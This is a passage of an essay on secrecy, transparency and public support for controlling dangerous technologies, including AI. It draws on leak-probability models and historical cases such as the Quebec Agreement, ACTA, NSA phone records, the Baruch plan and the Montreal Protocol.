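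A forced ranking shows which messages people prefer, but one has to come last even if they all work. Choosing a sentence in a survey is also much easier than calling a legislator. In focus groups, people cared about losing their jobs but rarely connected this with political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. Each theme had only three messages, and an odd one about AI as a therapist lowered the mental-health score. The test also came eleven months before AI companies issued warnings in September 2026 that may have made extinction seem less remote.

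Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will produce rules that also reduce catastrophic ones. After a teenager's suicide, for example, legislators might require AI companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers. An inspectorate looking for more dangerous capabilities could use the same tests and audits. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that legislators might stop at parental controls. The ballot measures against data centres were similarly limited, because they left companies free to build elsewhere.

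One objection is that this strategy hides the real motive. A campaigner who fears extinction but speaks only about children comes close to what Leahy and Alfour called lying. The strategy is also in a published paper, so opponents can quote it.

I think a campaigner can fairly use an everyday harm to win support for a rule if that harm would justify the rule on its own. A parent who supports safety tests because chatbots have harmed teenagers gets what she was promised, even if the campaigner also has another reason for wanting them. But a worldwide cap on training would do little for her, because small models can harm teenagers too, so a campaigner who used her fear to win support for the cap would be misleading her. He could begin with the harm to teenagers and then say that he also wants international limits because he thinks larger systems might kill everyone. Some listeners will withdraw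 their support at that point, but they would probably have done so anyway once they found out.

### Praise, criticism and correction

Once a plan is public, its supporters lose control of what people hear about it. *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021), by the political scientists Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg, tested how praise and criticism affect public confidence in such organisations. Its experiments covered five organisations and involved almost 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some participants read praise or criticism of an organisation from national governments, civil society groups or the organisation itself. Participants then rated their confidence in it.

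Criticism changed people's confidence in the organisations more than praise did. Messages from governments and civil society groups also had more influence than messages from the organisations themselves. It made little difference whether a message was about how an organisation made decisions or what it achieved. The effects were modest, a fraction of a point on a 0-to-10 scale, but each participant saw very little material. A politician who attacks a treaty every week for a year might do more damage, or people might stop listening.

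This means an AI inspectorate's own press office would be among its least persuasive defenders. Member governments would have to defend it at home, and a minister who blames the inspectors for an unpopular decision could undo much of the praise.

Correcting false claims works better than people often assume. In a 2021 study, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks reduced belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

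People can accept a correction without changing sides. When Brendan Nyhan and colleagues corrected false statements Donald Trump made during the 2016 American election campaign, his supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him no less. Similarly, someone who learns that the WHO can't order lockdowns may still dislike the WHO. Corrections also have to be accurate. In early 2023, an official would have been wrong to dismiss all talk of compulsory WHO recommendations as a myth, because an amendment to make them compulsory was under negotiation.

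### Rewording an announcement

Suppose several governments agree that companies must report any training run above 10^25 FLOP, about what 16,000 H100s can do in a week. Their press office drafts this announcement:

> World leaders today took a historic step towards global governance of AI. A new international authority will oversee the world's computing power to save humanity from extinction. Leading AI companies have welcomed the agreement, which is purely technical and does not affect national sovereignty. Claims to the contrary are misinformation.

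Almost every phrase is likely to provoke one of the reactions described above. The table shows what the governments could say instead, assuming the new statements are true.

| Draft | Replacement | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "a historic step towards global governance of AI" | "Companies must report their largest AI training runs. Home computers are far below the threshold." | "Towards" suggests a larger plan without saying where it stops. |
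| "A new international authority will oversee the world's computing power" | "Companies report to their own government, which shares the reports with a joint office. The office cannot enter buildings, stop a training run or fine anyone." | People need to learn what the office cannot do at the same time as what it can. |
| "to save humanity from extinction" | "We want early warning of systems that could help criminals shut down hospitals. Some of us also fear that a future system could escape human control and kill everyone." | The hospital gives people something familiar to picture, and the second sentence keeps the more alarming motive in the open. |
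| "Leading AI companies have welcomed the agreement" | "Three AI companies asked for this rule, and it applies to them from the first day. We have published their comments on the draft and the names of everyone who funded our outside advisers." | Readers can check for themselves who gains. |
| "purely technical and does not affect national sovereignty" | "Each country gives up the right to keep these reports to itself. Parliament will vote on the agreement in March, and we can leave with a year's notice." | A treaty does limit what a state may do, and denying it would make the rest less believable. |
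| "Claims to the contrary are misinformation" | "The agreement does not limit how much anyone may train. Some members want a limit later, which would need a new treaty and another vote." | The draft insults doubters without answering them. The replacement tells them what might come next. |

The governments could test both versions before publishing either. They would show each version to a random half of a sample, ask people what the joint office is allowed to do, and then ask whether they support the agreement. If people who read the new version understand the office's powers better but support the agreement less, they object to the agreement itself, and the governments would have to change its terms.

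## How secret arrangements come out, and what follows

Governments that keep a plan secret avoid having to announce it, but someone else may reveal it. In the earlier comparison, a covert attempt was a better choice than an open one only if it had more than a 37.5 per cent chance of lasting once it had started. Whether real secret plans last that often depends on how many people know about them and what happens when one of those people talks.

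### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, set out to show that nobody could have faked the Moon landings, because too many people would have had to keep quiet for too long. His model gives everyone who knows a secret the same small chance, p, of giving it away in any year, on purpose or by accident. One leak is enough to end the secret. If N people know, the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a steady yearly rate, so the chance of exposure by year t is

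L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

Grimes estimated p from three scandals. The lowest figure came from PRISM, a programme that collected data from internet companies for the US National Security Agency (NSA) and that the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff as people who knew about the programme, and assumed that it had run for six years and had at least a 50% chance of being exposed in that time. These assumptions make p about 4.09 in a million.

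If 10,000 officials, inspectors and engineers know the real purpose of a covert AI regime, the exposure rate is about 0.04 a year. The chance of exposure is then 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18 per cent, over five years and 1 − exp(−0.8), or 55 per cent, over twenty. That leaves a 45 per cent chance that the secret survives twenty years, which is above the 37.5 per cent threshold. The chance of survival falls below the threshold in the twenty-fifth year, or in the ninth if 30,000 people know.

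Five weeks after the paper appeared, Grimes (2016) published a *Correction* fixing an error that doesn't affect this calculation. The error concerned secrets that fewer people hold as time passes, for instance because the participants grow old and die. For these secrets, the original formula showed the total chance of exposure falling after some years, which is impossible because a secret that has come out stays out. The corrected formula adds up the risk over time, so the total never falls.

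The bigger problem is the value of p. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes estimated it from three secrets that had come out, and nobody can count the ones that never did. Grimes admits that this may make p too high. But counting all NSA staff as keepers of the secret makes it too low, because most of them presumably knew nothing about PRISM. The table uses invented alternative assumptions to show how much each problem could matter for a secret that 10,000 people share.

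| Assumption about the NSA case | Exposed within 5 years | Exposed within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 people knew, and exposure within six years was an even chance (Grimes) | 18% | 55% |
| Only 3,000 people knew | 81% | Over 99% |
| Only one in ten such secrets comes out within six years | 3% | 11% |
| Both changes | 25% | 68% |

This range is too wide for two governments to predict from the formula whether their secret will last. The formula is more useful for comparing plans, because halving the number of people who know a secret roughly halves the yearly risk of exposure. On Grimes's figures, the risk stays below 5 per cent over ten years only if no more than 1,257 people share the secret, which is about half the International Atomic Energy Agency's staff of about 2,500. Over fifty years, the limit is 251 people.

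Hagen also questions who counts as a possible leaker, since the three people who exposed Grimes's scandals had come across the wrongdoing at work and taken no part in it. A customs officer who wondered why certain shipments never left the port could expose a covert chip regime in the same way. One leak doesn't always end a secret, because people may ignore or disbelieve it. Some secrets have also served their purpose by the time they come out. That supports the case for a brief covert operation, but a regime meant to last decades would have to keep working after it was exposed.

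### The Quebec Agreement

On 19 August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed an agreement at Quebec under which British scientists joined the American project to build an atomic bomb. Each country promised not to use the bomb on anyone else without the other's consent. In September 1944 the two leaders added a note promising that "full collaboration" would continue after the war until both governments agreed to end it. Congress did not know about either document. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the note.

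Congress therefore passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 without knowing what the president had promised. The Act, introduced by Senator Brien McMahon, put a civilian commission in charge of the American programme and made sharing restricted data a crime that could carry the death penalty. It ended the technical cooperation Britain had been counting on.

The agreement came out in stages. Hansard (1951) records an MP's claim to have revealed some details in October 1945, but Congress passed the Act nine months later without having seen the text. In May 1947 the Truman administration told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about the agreement. The British public didn't learn the terms until April 1954, when Churchill disclosed them in the Commons. Hansard (1954) records one MP accusing him of doing so "for party advantage".

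In 1947 the committee was angry that Britain could veto the use of American bombs. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* describes a meeting that November at which Senator Arthur Vandenberg said he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain unless the administration got rid of the veto and obtained more uranium. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto and most of its uranium stockpile in return for technical information in nine agreed areas.

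Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told the committee what the government had agreed, though the public still did not know. He assured members that the new deal was not "one of those mysterious under-cover arrangements" of the war years. He also explained that it took the form of the minutes of a meeting, which his lawyers thought did not need Senate approval, and said he hoped not to give each member a copy.

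Churchill showed McMahon the Quebec text in January 1952. *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes the senator's reply: "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." But he was speaking to an aggrieved ally, and the Act had other causes. In February 1946, while the bill was before Congress, Americans learned that a Soviet spy ring had been operating in Canada. The news strengthened those who wanted to share nothing.

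American officials had also begun to hold back before the Act passed. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* recounts British complaints in the spring of 1946 that cooperation was "neither full nor effective". The Americans were reluctant to sign a replacement agreement partly because Article 102 of the UN Charter would have required them to register it, and publicity might have upset the UN's talks on controlling atomic energy. The duty is weak, but here it helped discourage a second secret agreement.

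So secrecy was probably not the only cause of the breach, but it deprived Britain of its best argument, because Congress could not consider a promise it did not know about. Britain secretly began its own bomb programme in January 1947, and the two countries had no lasting nuclear agreement until 1958.

### The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement

From 2008 to 2010 the European Union, the United States, Japan and eight other governments negotiated behind closed doors the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which called for stricter enforcement of trademarks and copyright. They announced the talks and their purpose but kept the text from the public and from most legislators, whereas the governments in the Quebec case hid the whole agreement. In 2009 the US trade office refused a request for documents on grounds of national security.

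A discussion paper on the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement appeared on WikiLeaks in May 2008, and a French campaign group put a full draft online in March 2010. The negotiating governments published an official draft that April and the final text before the end of the year. The final text had been public for over a year when the EU and 22 of its members signed the agreement in January 2012.

Even so, protests spread from Poland across Europe that winter. Members of the European Parliament received many calls and emails, and a petition that, according to the Benton Institute's *European Parliament rejects ACTA*, had 2.8 million signatures. On 4 July 2012 the Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. Associated Press' *EU Parliament rejects ACTA anti-piracy treaty* (2012) called the result a humiliation for the EU, which had helped start the negotiations.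 Only Japan ratified ACTA, and the agreement never took effect.

EU officials had insisted that ACTA would change nothing in European law. But a leaked draft mentioned cutting off internet customers who repeatedly infringed copyright, and many people still believed the treaty required this after negotiators had dropped it. Because officials had kept the drafts secret, they were in a poor position to correct that belief.

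The Parliament's president, Martin Schulz, complained that the talks had lacked transparency, but he and most members also objected that the text was too vague. David Martin, who handled the agreement for the Parliament, feared that this vagueness would endanger civil liberties. More open talks might have exposed the problem while the governments could still fix the wording.

ACTA is an awkward case for people who favour private talks followed by a public text and a vote, because it followed that order and still failed. Once the governments had settled the text, the Parliament could only accept or reject it, so members who wanted a clearer definition could get one only by voting the whole agreement down.

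### The phone-records programme

After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2006 a court that sits in secret approved the collection under the Patriot Act. The intelligence committees in Congress knew about it, but the public and many other legislators did not. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who did know, asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and then, "Not wittingly".

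*USA Today* had reported much of the story in May 2006. The government did not confirm it, some of the companies named denied taking part, and the programme continued for years. In June 2013 *The Guardian* published a court order to the phone company Verizon, which Snowden had copied, and the government could hardly deny a document from its own court.

A federal oversight board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme. Congress ended bulk collection the next month and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA gave up the replacement programme in 2019.

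The public did not reject the programme at once. In a Pew poll taken just after the first reports, 56 per cent of Americans thought it acceptable for the NSA to track phone calls to investigate terrorism. On a differently worded question, approval of the government's surveillance fell from 50 per cent in July to 40 per cent the following January. If the government had argued for the programme publicly in 2006, it might have won, at least for a while, but it would also have had to show that the records were useful, which it did not have to do while the programme was secret.

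Exposure also affected companies' compliance. In 2014 Apple and Google announced that new phones would encrypt their contents by default, over the FBI director's objections. A technology control regime would depend on similar companies to report honestly.

### The cloud test in Alameda

Marine cloud brightening would cool the Earth by spraying fine sea salt into the air so that clouds reflect more sunlight. In April 2024 researchers led by the University of Washington tested a sprayer on the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They had left the museum's staff to deal with the city. The mayor, Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft, learned about the test from the *New York Times*.

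City officials halted the test in May, after a total of about 20 minutes of spraying, and the council voted unanimously in June not to let it resume. The city's consultants had found no measurable health risk from the spray.

A year later, *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show* (Hiar, 2025) revealed more, drawing on over 400 documents that a news organisation had obtained from the university. The team had talked to donors and consultants about a second test that would have created clouds over 3,900 square miles of ocean. Before a meeting with the museum, someone on the team had texted, "I'd avoid scaring them overly".

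The programme's director, Sarah Doherty, responded in SRM360's *New Details Emerge on Cancelled Outdoor SRM Experiment in Alameda*. She accepted that the team had waited too long to inform the public, but denied that it was working towards the larger test. She said the descriptions were hypothetical and drew on published papers. This defence is partly fair, because anyone who read the journals could have found the idea. But the research plan that the team sent to a funder made the ocean test depend on success in Alameda, and residents had no reason to search scientific papers for a follow-up to an experiment they hadn't heard of.

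The researchers had hoped to borrow government ships and aircraft for the later work. After the council's vote, Doherty told colleagues that access to federal aircraft "isn't going to happen any time soon". Donald Trump's election then made federal support even less likely, for reasons that had little to do with Alameda.

David Keith, who helped lead a cancelled Harvard experiment in the same field, argues that nobody would do controversial research if it had to wait for some kind of large-scale consensus. But the mayor of Alameda wanted to hear about the experiment before it started, which is a smaller request than asking for the world's agreement. Local and indigenous groups take an active part in cloud brightening research over the Great Barrier Reef.

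### Why Crypto AG's secret lasted

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. The agencies had it weaken many of the machines so they could read customers' messages. Neither the customers nor most of the staff knew. The Germans sold their share in 1993, and the CIA stayed on as owner until 2018. The *Washington Post* and two European broadcasters published the story in February 2020, using the agencies' internal histories.

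The secret leaked before then. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. Bühler had known nothing about the owners, but after his release he told Swiss journalists what he had come to suspect. In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had rigged the machines. The company denied everything. Several governments suspended their contracts, but Iran soon started buying from the company again.

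The operation survived partly because few people could prove the story. An engineer might notice a weak cipher without knowing who had asked for it, and until 2020 no journalist had published an internal document that proved it, as the Verizon order did for the phone records. The operation also mostly deceived foreign governments, which could not vote out the elected officials who oversaw the CIA.

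The other reason is that Crypto AG's victims only had to keep buying a product they liked, whereas a control regime has to tell companies what they may not do. Even the supplier clubs, which kept their meetings confidential, needed members to issue export rules that companies could read. Two governments might be able to hide their reasons for limiting AI training, but they could not hide the limit.

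When the ownership came out, neutral Switzerland suffered much of the political damage. A parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993, and the government had to explain why it had let a Swiss company spy for others.

### Harm from the secrecy and harm from the plan

When a secret arrangement comes out, people can be angry about what the government did or about the secrecy. Alameda comes closest to a case of anger about secrecy, since the city's consultants thought the spray was harmless. In the phone-records case, the court objected to the collection itself. But real cases rarely separate the two causes, so researchers have run experiments in which people judge the same decision made with different degrees of openness.

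Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin and colleagues (2014) had people read about decisions in schools, some made openly and some behind closed doors. Openness could make people more willing to accept the procedure. But private meetings followed by a careful explanation of the reasons won about as much acceptance as public meetings, unless the public discussion came close to an ideal exchange of arguments. Like the research on bargaining, this favours closed-door talks that end in a full public explanation.

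People may also forgive secrecy if the policy works. In Rachel Myrick's (2020) survey experiments on American foreign policy, the success of an operation mattered more to people than whether the government had kept it secret. Covert AI control would have trouble earning this forgiveness, because success would mean that a disaster did not happen. Officials who had just been caught hiding the regime would have to persuade the public that it had prevented one.

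Lying seems to do more lasting damage than silence. Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow (2006) had people play a game over several rounds in which they could entrust money to a partner who might keep it all. Trust recovered when the partner was selfish at first and then fair, but it never fully recovered if he had also lied about his intentions, even after an apology, a promise and a run of fair behaviour. The stakes were small and the players were strangers, so the result may not apply to governments, which people judge partly along party lines. If it does, Clapper's denial did lasting damage that the programme alone would not have done.

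In that case, a ministry that refuses to discuss its chip licences takes a smaller risk than one that passes them off as a measure against smuggling. The ministry that refuses only has to explain its silence, while the other would be asking for trust from people who know it has already misled them about the same licences.

### Whether later, open proposals suffer

If a government could start again openly after its secret plan was exposed, with as good a chance of success as before, it would lose little but time by trying secrecy first. Much of the practical case against covert plans therefore depends on whether exposure makes a later, open attempt less likely to succeed.

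The clearest evidence that exposing a secret operation can damage trust in honest programmes comes from Pakistan. In 2011 the CIA was looking for Osama bin Laden and had a Pakistani doctor run a vaccination drive in Abbottabad, hoping to get DNA from the people in bin Laden's compound. *The Guardian* revealed this in July, and the Taliban used the story to discredit vaccinators. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found that vaccination rates then fell, and fell most in districts where Islamist parties had more support. The vaccines had not changed, but parents had learned that a health campaign could be a cover for something else, and this harmed campaigns that had no hidden purpose. In 2014 the White House said that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes this way.

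Snowden's disclosures also damaged a public agreement, Safe Harbor, which had let companies move Europeans' personal data to the United States since 2000. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, brought a complaint after reading about PRISM, and the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015. The court later struck down its replacement too. The surveillance itself, rather than its secrecy, caused this damage, since the judges would presumably have objected to it even if Congress had debated it in public.

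After ACTA, the European Commission became more open, and from January 2015 it published many of its proposals for a trade agreement with the United States. Campaigners still collected more than three million signatures against that agreement, and the talks had stalled by the end of 2016. Opponents had other grievances, including food standards and special courts for investors, so ACTA doesn't explain all of the opposition. In December 2018 the same Parliament approved a trade agreement with Japan by 474 votes to 152, so the exposure of one negotiation evidently did not make its members reject every later agreement.

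For climate engineering, the effect is harder to isolate. Florida banned the release of chemicals to alter the weather or the climate in June 2025, but false stories about aircraft trails had been building support for such bans for years. That August, the EPA (2025) said on its website that the Alameda test may have been the precursor of a larger experiment "not previously disclosed to the public". People who already believed in secret weather programmes could now cite a government page about an undisclosed plan. The next team that asks a city for permission will have to answer questions about it.

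The way a secret comes out may affect how much damage it does. In mock trials, Kipling Williams and colleagues (1993) found that a damaging fact hurt a defendant less when his own lawyer mentioned it first. The Truman administration itself disclosed the Quebec Agreement to the Joint Committee, and six months later, after consulting the committee, it reopened talks with Britain. Clapper had a similar chance to disclose first in March 2013, because Wyden's office had sent him the question a day in advance.

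## Four technology regimes that won or lost public support

It matters less whether a government hides a plan if the control regime can work without public support. People who put consent first think a regime needs that support before it begins, advocates of quiet agreement think support can come later, and defenders of secrecy think a regime can sometimes do without it.

Four attempts to control a technology had different outcomes, so they offer a limited test of these views. After 1945 most Americans wanted talks on international control of atomic energy, but the talks failed. In 1963 the US Senate easily approved a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Every UN member is now a party to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The European Union's system for approving genetically modified crops broke down soon after the first products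 reached the shops.

Each case study covers who wanted the regime, what burdens it placed on ordinary people, how open it was, how public opinion changed, and whether opinion or something else decided the outcome.

### Atomic energy after 1945

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb thought that no country could safely keep it to itself. In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to find an alternative. Its consultants, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The consultants did not think inspections would be enough, so they wanted the authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries,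 so that no country would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

The government published the report in March 1946 and sold it for 20 cents. It described the hope that reactor fuel could be "denatured" by adding something that would make it useless for bombs. Readers questioned this, and a group of Manhattan Project scientists met within two weeks to review it, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Denaturing did not work as hoped, so publication had drawn attention to a real weakness.

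Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, made it harsher. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe his main changes. Violators would face swift punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and private companies would keep their mines. The plan would start with a survey of Soviet uranium, and the United States would keep its bombs until a later stage. The Soviet Union wanted every bomb destroyed first, within three months. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect vetoed it.

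The plan would have placed almost no burden on ordinary Americans, and many of them liked parts of it. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) collected 131 poll questions on the subject. In July 1946, 77 per cent thought an international body should be able to punish people who tried to make nuclear weapons. From 1947 to 1949, a narrow majority favoured putting American atomic plants under international control, even after the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

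But in September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the "secret" of the bomb with other countries, although 90 per cent doubted that the United States could keep it for long. Eberhart (1947) reported that, in long interviews from the summer of 1946, people who had heard of the United Nations overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb. Most of them thought this meant giving the secret to foreigners. Many had just said that other countries would soon have the bomb, but did not connect the two answers.

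Nearly everyone Eberhart's interviewers spoke to had heard of the bomb, but half said they were not at all worried about it. One person knew the bomb could destroy whole cities but left the worrying to the government. A third of the public could not say what the United Nations was for.

### The movement for world government

Some campaigners thought international control didn't go far enough, because an authority that could take uranium away from a great power would have to be stronger than that power. Emery Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace*, a bestseller in 1945, argued that wars would continue as long as nations remained sovereign. United World Federalists, an American group founded in 1947, had nearly 50,000 members in 1949. That year, more than 90 members of the House of Representatives sponsored a resolution to make world federation an aim of American foreign policy.

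In a 1946 Gallup poll, 54 per cent of Americans wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government with control over every country's armed forces, including their own. Only 24 per cent were against. Eberhart's interviews suggest that few had thought about what this would involve. People in her survey accepted world organisation in principle, but opposed a loan to Britain and complained that their government gave in too much to other countries.

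Support for the movement faded as the Cold War began. About twenty state legislatures had passed resolutions in favour of world federation, and many withdrew them after war broke out in Korea in 1950. The movement had never won much support in the Soviet Union. When Albert Einstein called for world government in 1947, four leading Soviet scientists replied in an open letter that such a government would serve American monopolies.

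### What American opinion could and could not do

Public opinion seems to have helped start the atomic talks. Most of Truman's foreign policy advisers opposed international control, but Graham argues that overwhelming public support for negotiations made it hard for them to keep the subject off the agenda. Byrnes cared enough about public opinion to have a national poll completed within 24 hours. However, Truman credits pressure from the British prime minister in his memoirs, so Graham's argument depends partly on the timing.

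Baruch watched the polls closely too. When a member of his delegation suggested ending the talks, he replied, "We must go on until the public generally come to the opinion we have." The public largely did. The share of Americans who expected the Soviet Union to cooperate fell from an average in the high 40s per cent during the last three years of the war to the low 20s from 1947 to 1949. Graham thinks the advocates of control made this easier for Baruch by ignoring the polls. In late 1946, 68 per cent of Americans opposed stopping bomb production and destroying the existing bombs, but slightly more people supported than opposed a one-year pause in production to help the negotiations. Henry Wallace, the best-known critic of Baruch's plan, did not campaign for the pause.

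Better campaigning might have made the American offer more generous, but it would still have needed Stalin's agreement. He was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had several sufficient causes. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

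So considerable support in one country did not produce an agreement with a government that did not want one. Soviet citizens had no vote on the matter, and nobody could poll them.

### The test ban of 1963

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as expected and dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died that September. People in many countries began to worry about fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion in the air spreads over large distances.

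Strontium-90, one substance in the dust, behaves chemically like calcium. It settles on grass, cows pass it into their milk, and children who drink the milk store it in their bones and teeth. In December 1958 scientists and citizens in St Louis began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. Each child received a badge that read "I gave my tooth to science". The physician Louise Reiss, who ran the project, reported in *Science* in 1961 that strontium-90 levels had risen in the teeth of children born between 1951 and 1954. The study showed parents that bomb tests had left strontium-90 in their own children's bodies, though it did not show that the children were ill.

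Scientists, churches and new protest groups such as Women Strike for Peace demanded an end to nuclear testing. In a 1957 Gallup poll, 63 per cent of Americans supported stopping hydrogen bomb tests if every other country did the same. Most Americans would have had to buy or give up almost nothing under a ban, while weapons scientists and military planners stood to lose from it.

Even so, no treaty followed for six years. The obstacle was underground tests, which were hard to tell apart from small earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev offered two or three. The two governments then left underground tests out of the treaty. Each could detect explosions in the atmosphere, under water or in space without visiting the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

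The final negotiations were publicly announced but held in private. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that Kennedy and Khrushchev reopened the subject in private letters after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy announced new talks in a speech on 10 June 1963. They began in Moscow on 15 July and took ten days, and only a handful of officials in Washington could read the negotiators' cables. The Senate still had to vote on the published treaty.

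### Selling the treaty

A week before the talks, *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reported that 47 per cent of Americans supported an agreement without conditions, and another 26 per cent supported it if, for instance, Russia kept its word or allowed inspections. Another 17 per cent were opposed. But 82 per cent also approved of Kennedy's decision to resume testing after the Soviet Union had done so in 1961, so at least 55 per cent (73 plus 82, minus 100) must have supported both the agreement and the decision to resume testing. Many Americans wanted to stop testing if the Russians did and to continue if they didn't.

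Fallout probably mattered more in building the movement than it did to the average supporter in 1963. When members of the public were asked for their reasons, 16 per cent mentioned finding a way to end the tests, 11 per cent the risk of nuclear war, and 10 per cent fallout.

Letters gave a very different impression from polls. In the week after Kennedy's June speech, the White House received 896 letters about it and more than 28,000 about a bill on freight rates. According to Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who helped organise the campaign for the treaty, letters to Congress in early August ran about fifteen to one against it. Senators read such letters, although the people who wrote them were evidently a small and unusual part of the public.

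Kennedy had already appealed to the public in his televised *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kennedy, 1963) on 26 July, the day after the negotiators finished. A committee of business people, scientists and religious leaders placed advertisements and urged supporters to write to their senators. By September a Harris poll found about 81 per cent in favour. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, more than the 67 votes it would have needed if every senator had taken part.

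The campaign made it safer for senators to vote yes, but they had other reasons to do so. According to a page of the Senate debate in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), all but one of the committee's witnesses believed the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons. Kennedy also won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising to continue underground tests and to stay ready to resume testing in the air. Khrushchev had no Senate to persuade, and had his own reasons for wanting calmer relations after the Cuban missile crisis.

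The treaty has lasted, although France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the air for years. The signatories moved their testing underground, where the United States carried out most of its more than a thousand tests. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, one of its purposes, so a critic in The New York Review of Books (1970) was too harsh in calling it the "outstanding example" of disarmament talks as a "theater of delusion". But public interest collapsed once people felt safer. The historian Paul Boyer notes that 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, and 16 per cent did in 1964. The treaty survived without an active public, but the campaign for a complete ban had lost much of its audience.

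### The Montreal Protocol

Companies used gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. People liked CFCs because they don't burn or poison anyone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

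Many Americans stopped buying aerosols before anyone had measured a loss of ozone due to CFCs. According to Richard Benedick, later the chief American negotiator, sales of spray cans fell by nearly two-thirds before the government acted. Shoppers could easily switch to roll-on deodorants or pump sprays, which often cost less. One large manufacturer, S. C. Johnson, gave up CFC propellants in 1975, and the government banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans.

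The boycott did not extend to refrigerators and air conditioners. By the mid-1980s these and other uses of CFCs were growing, and world production was rising again. Companies resisted further limits until September 1986, when an alliance of about 500 American firms that made or used CFCs accepted the idea of an international limit, as did DuPont, the largest producer. An environmental group's lawsuit had given the US Environmental Protection Agency a deadline for deciding on new rules, so the companies could expect limits at home whatever happened abroad. An international agreement would at least bind their foreign competitors. European producers suspected that DuPont also had a substitute ready to sell.

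British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and pictures of it appeared around the world. The hole made the danger easier to imagine, though governments negotiated without proof that CFCs had caused it. In May 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the US interior secretary, had suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty. The resulting ridicule made it harder for opponents inside the administration to weaken the American position, and President Reagan supported strong controls.

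Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and the US Senate approved the agreement by 83 votes to none. In Britain the big consumer campaign came after the signing. Friends of the Earth threatened a boycott, and the leading aerosol makers promised in early 1988 to give up CFCs. Margaret Thatcher's government, which had resisted deep cuts, hosted a conference on saving the ozone layer in 1989.

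Even without the boycotts, the United States had a strong interest in signing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites official estimates that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of nearly $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On these figures, the United States would have come out ahead even if no other country had cut CFCs, with benefits of about $1.4 trillion.

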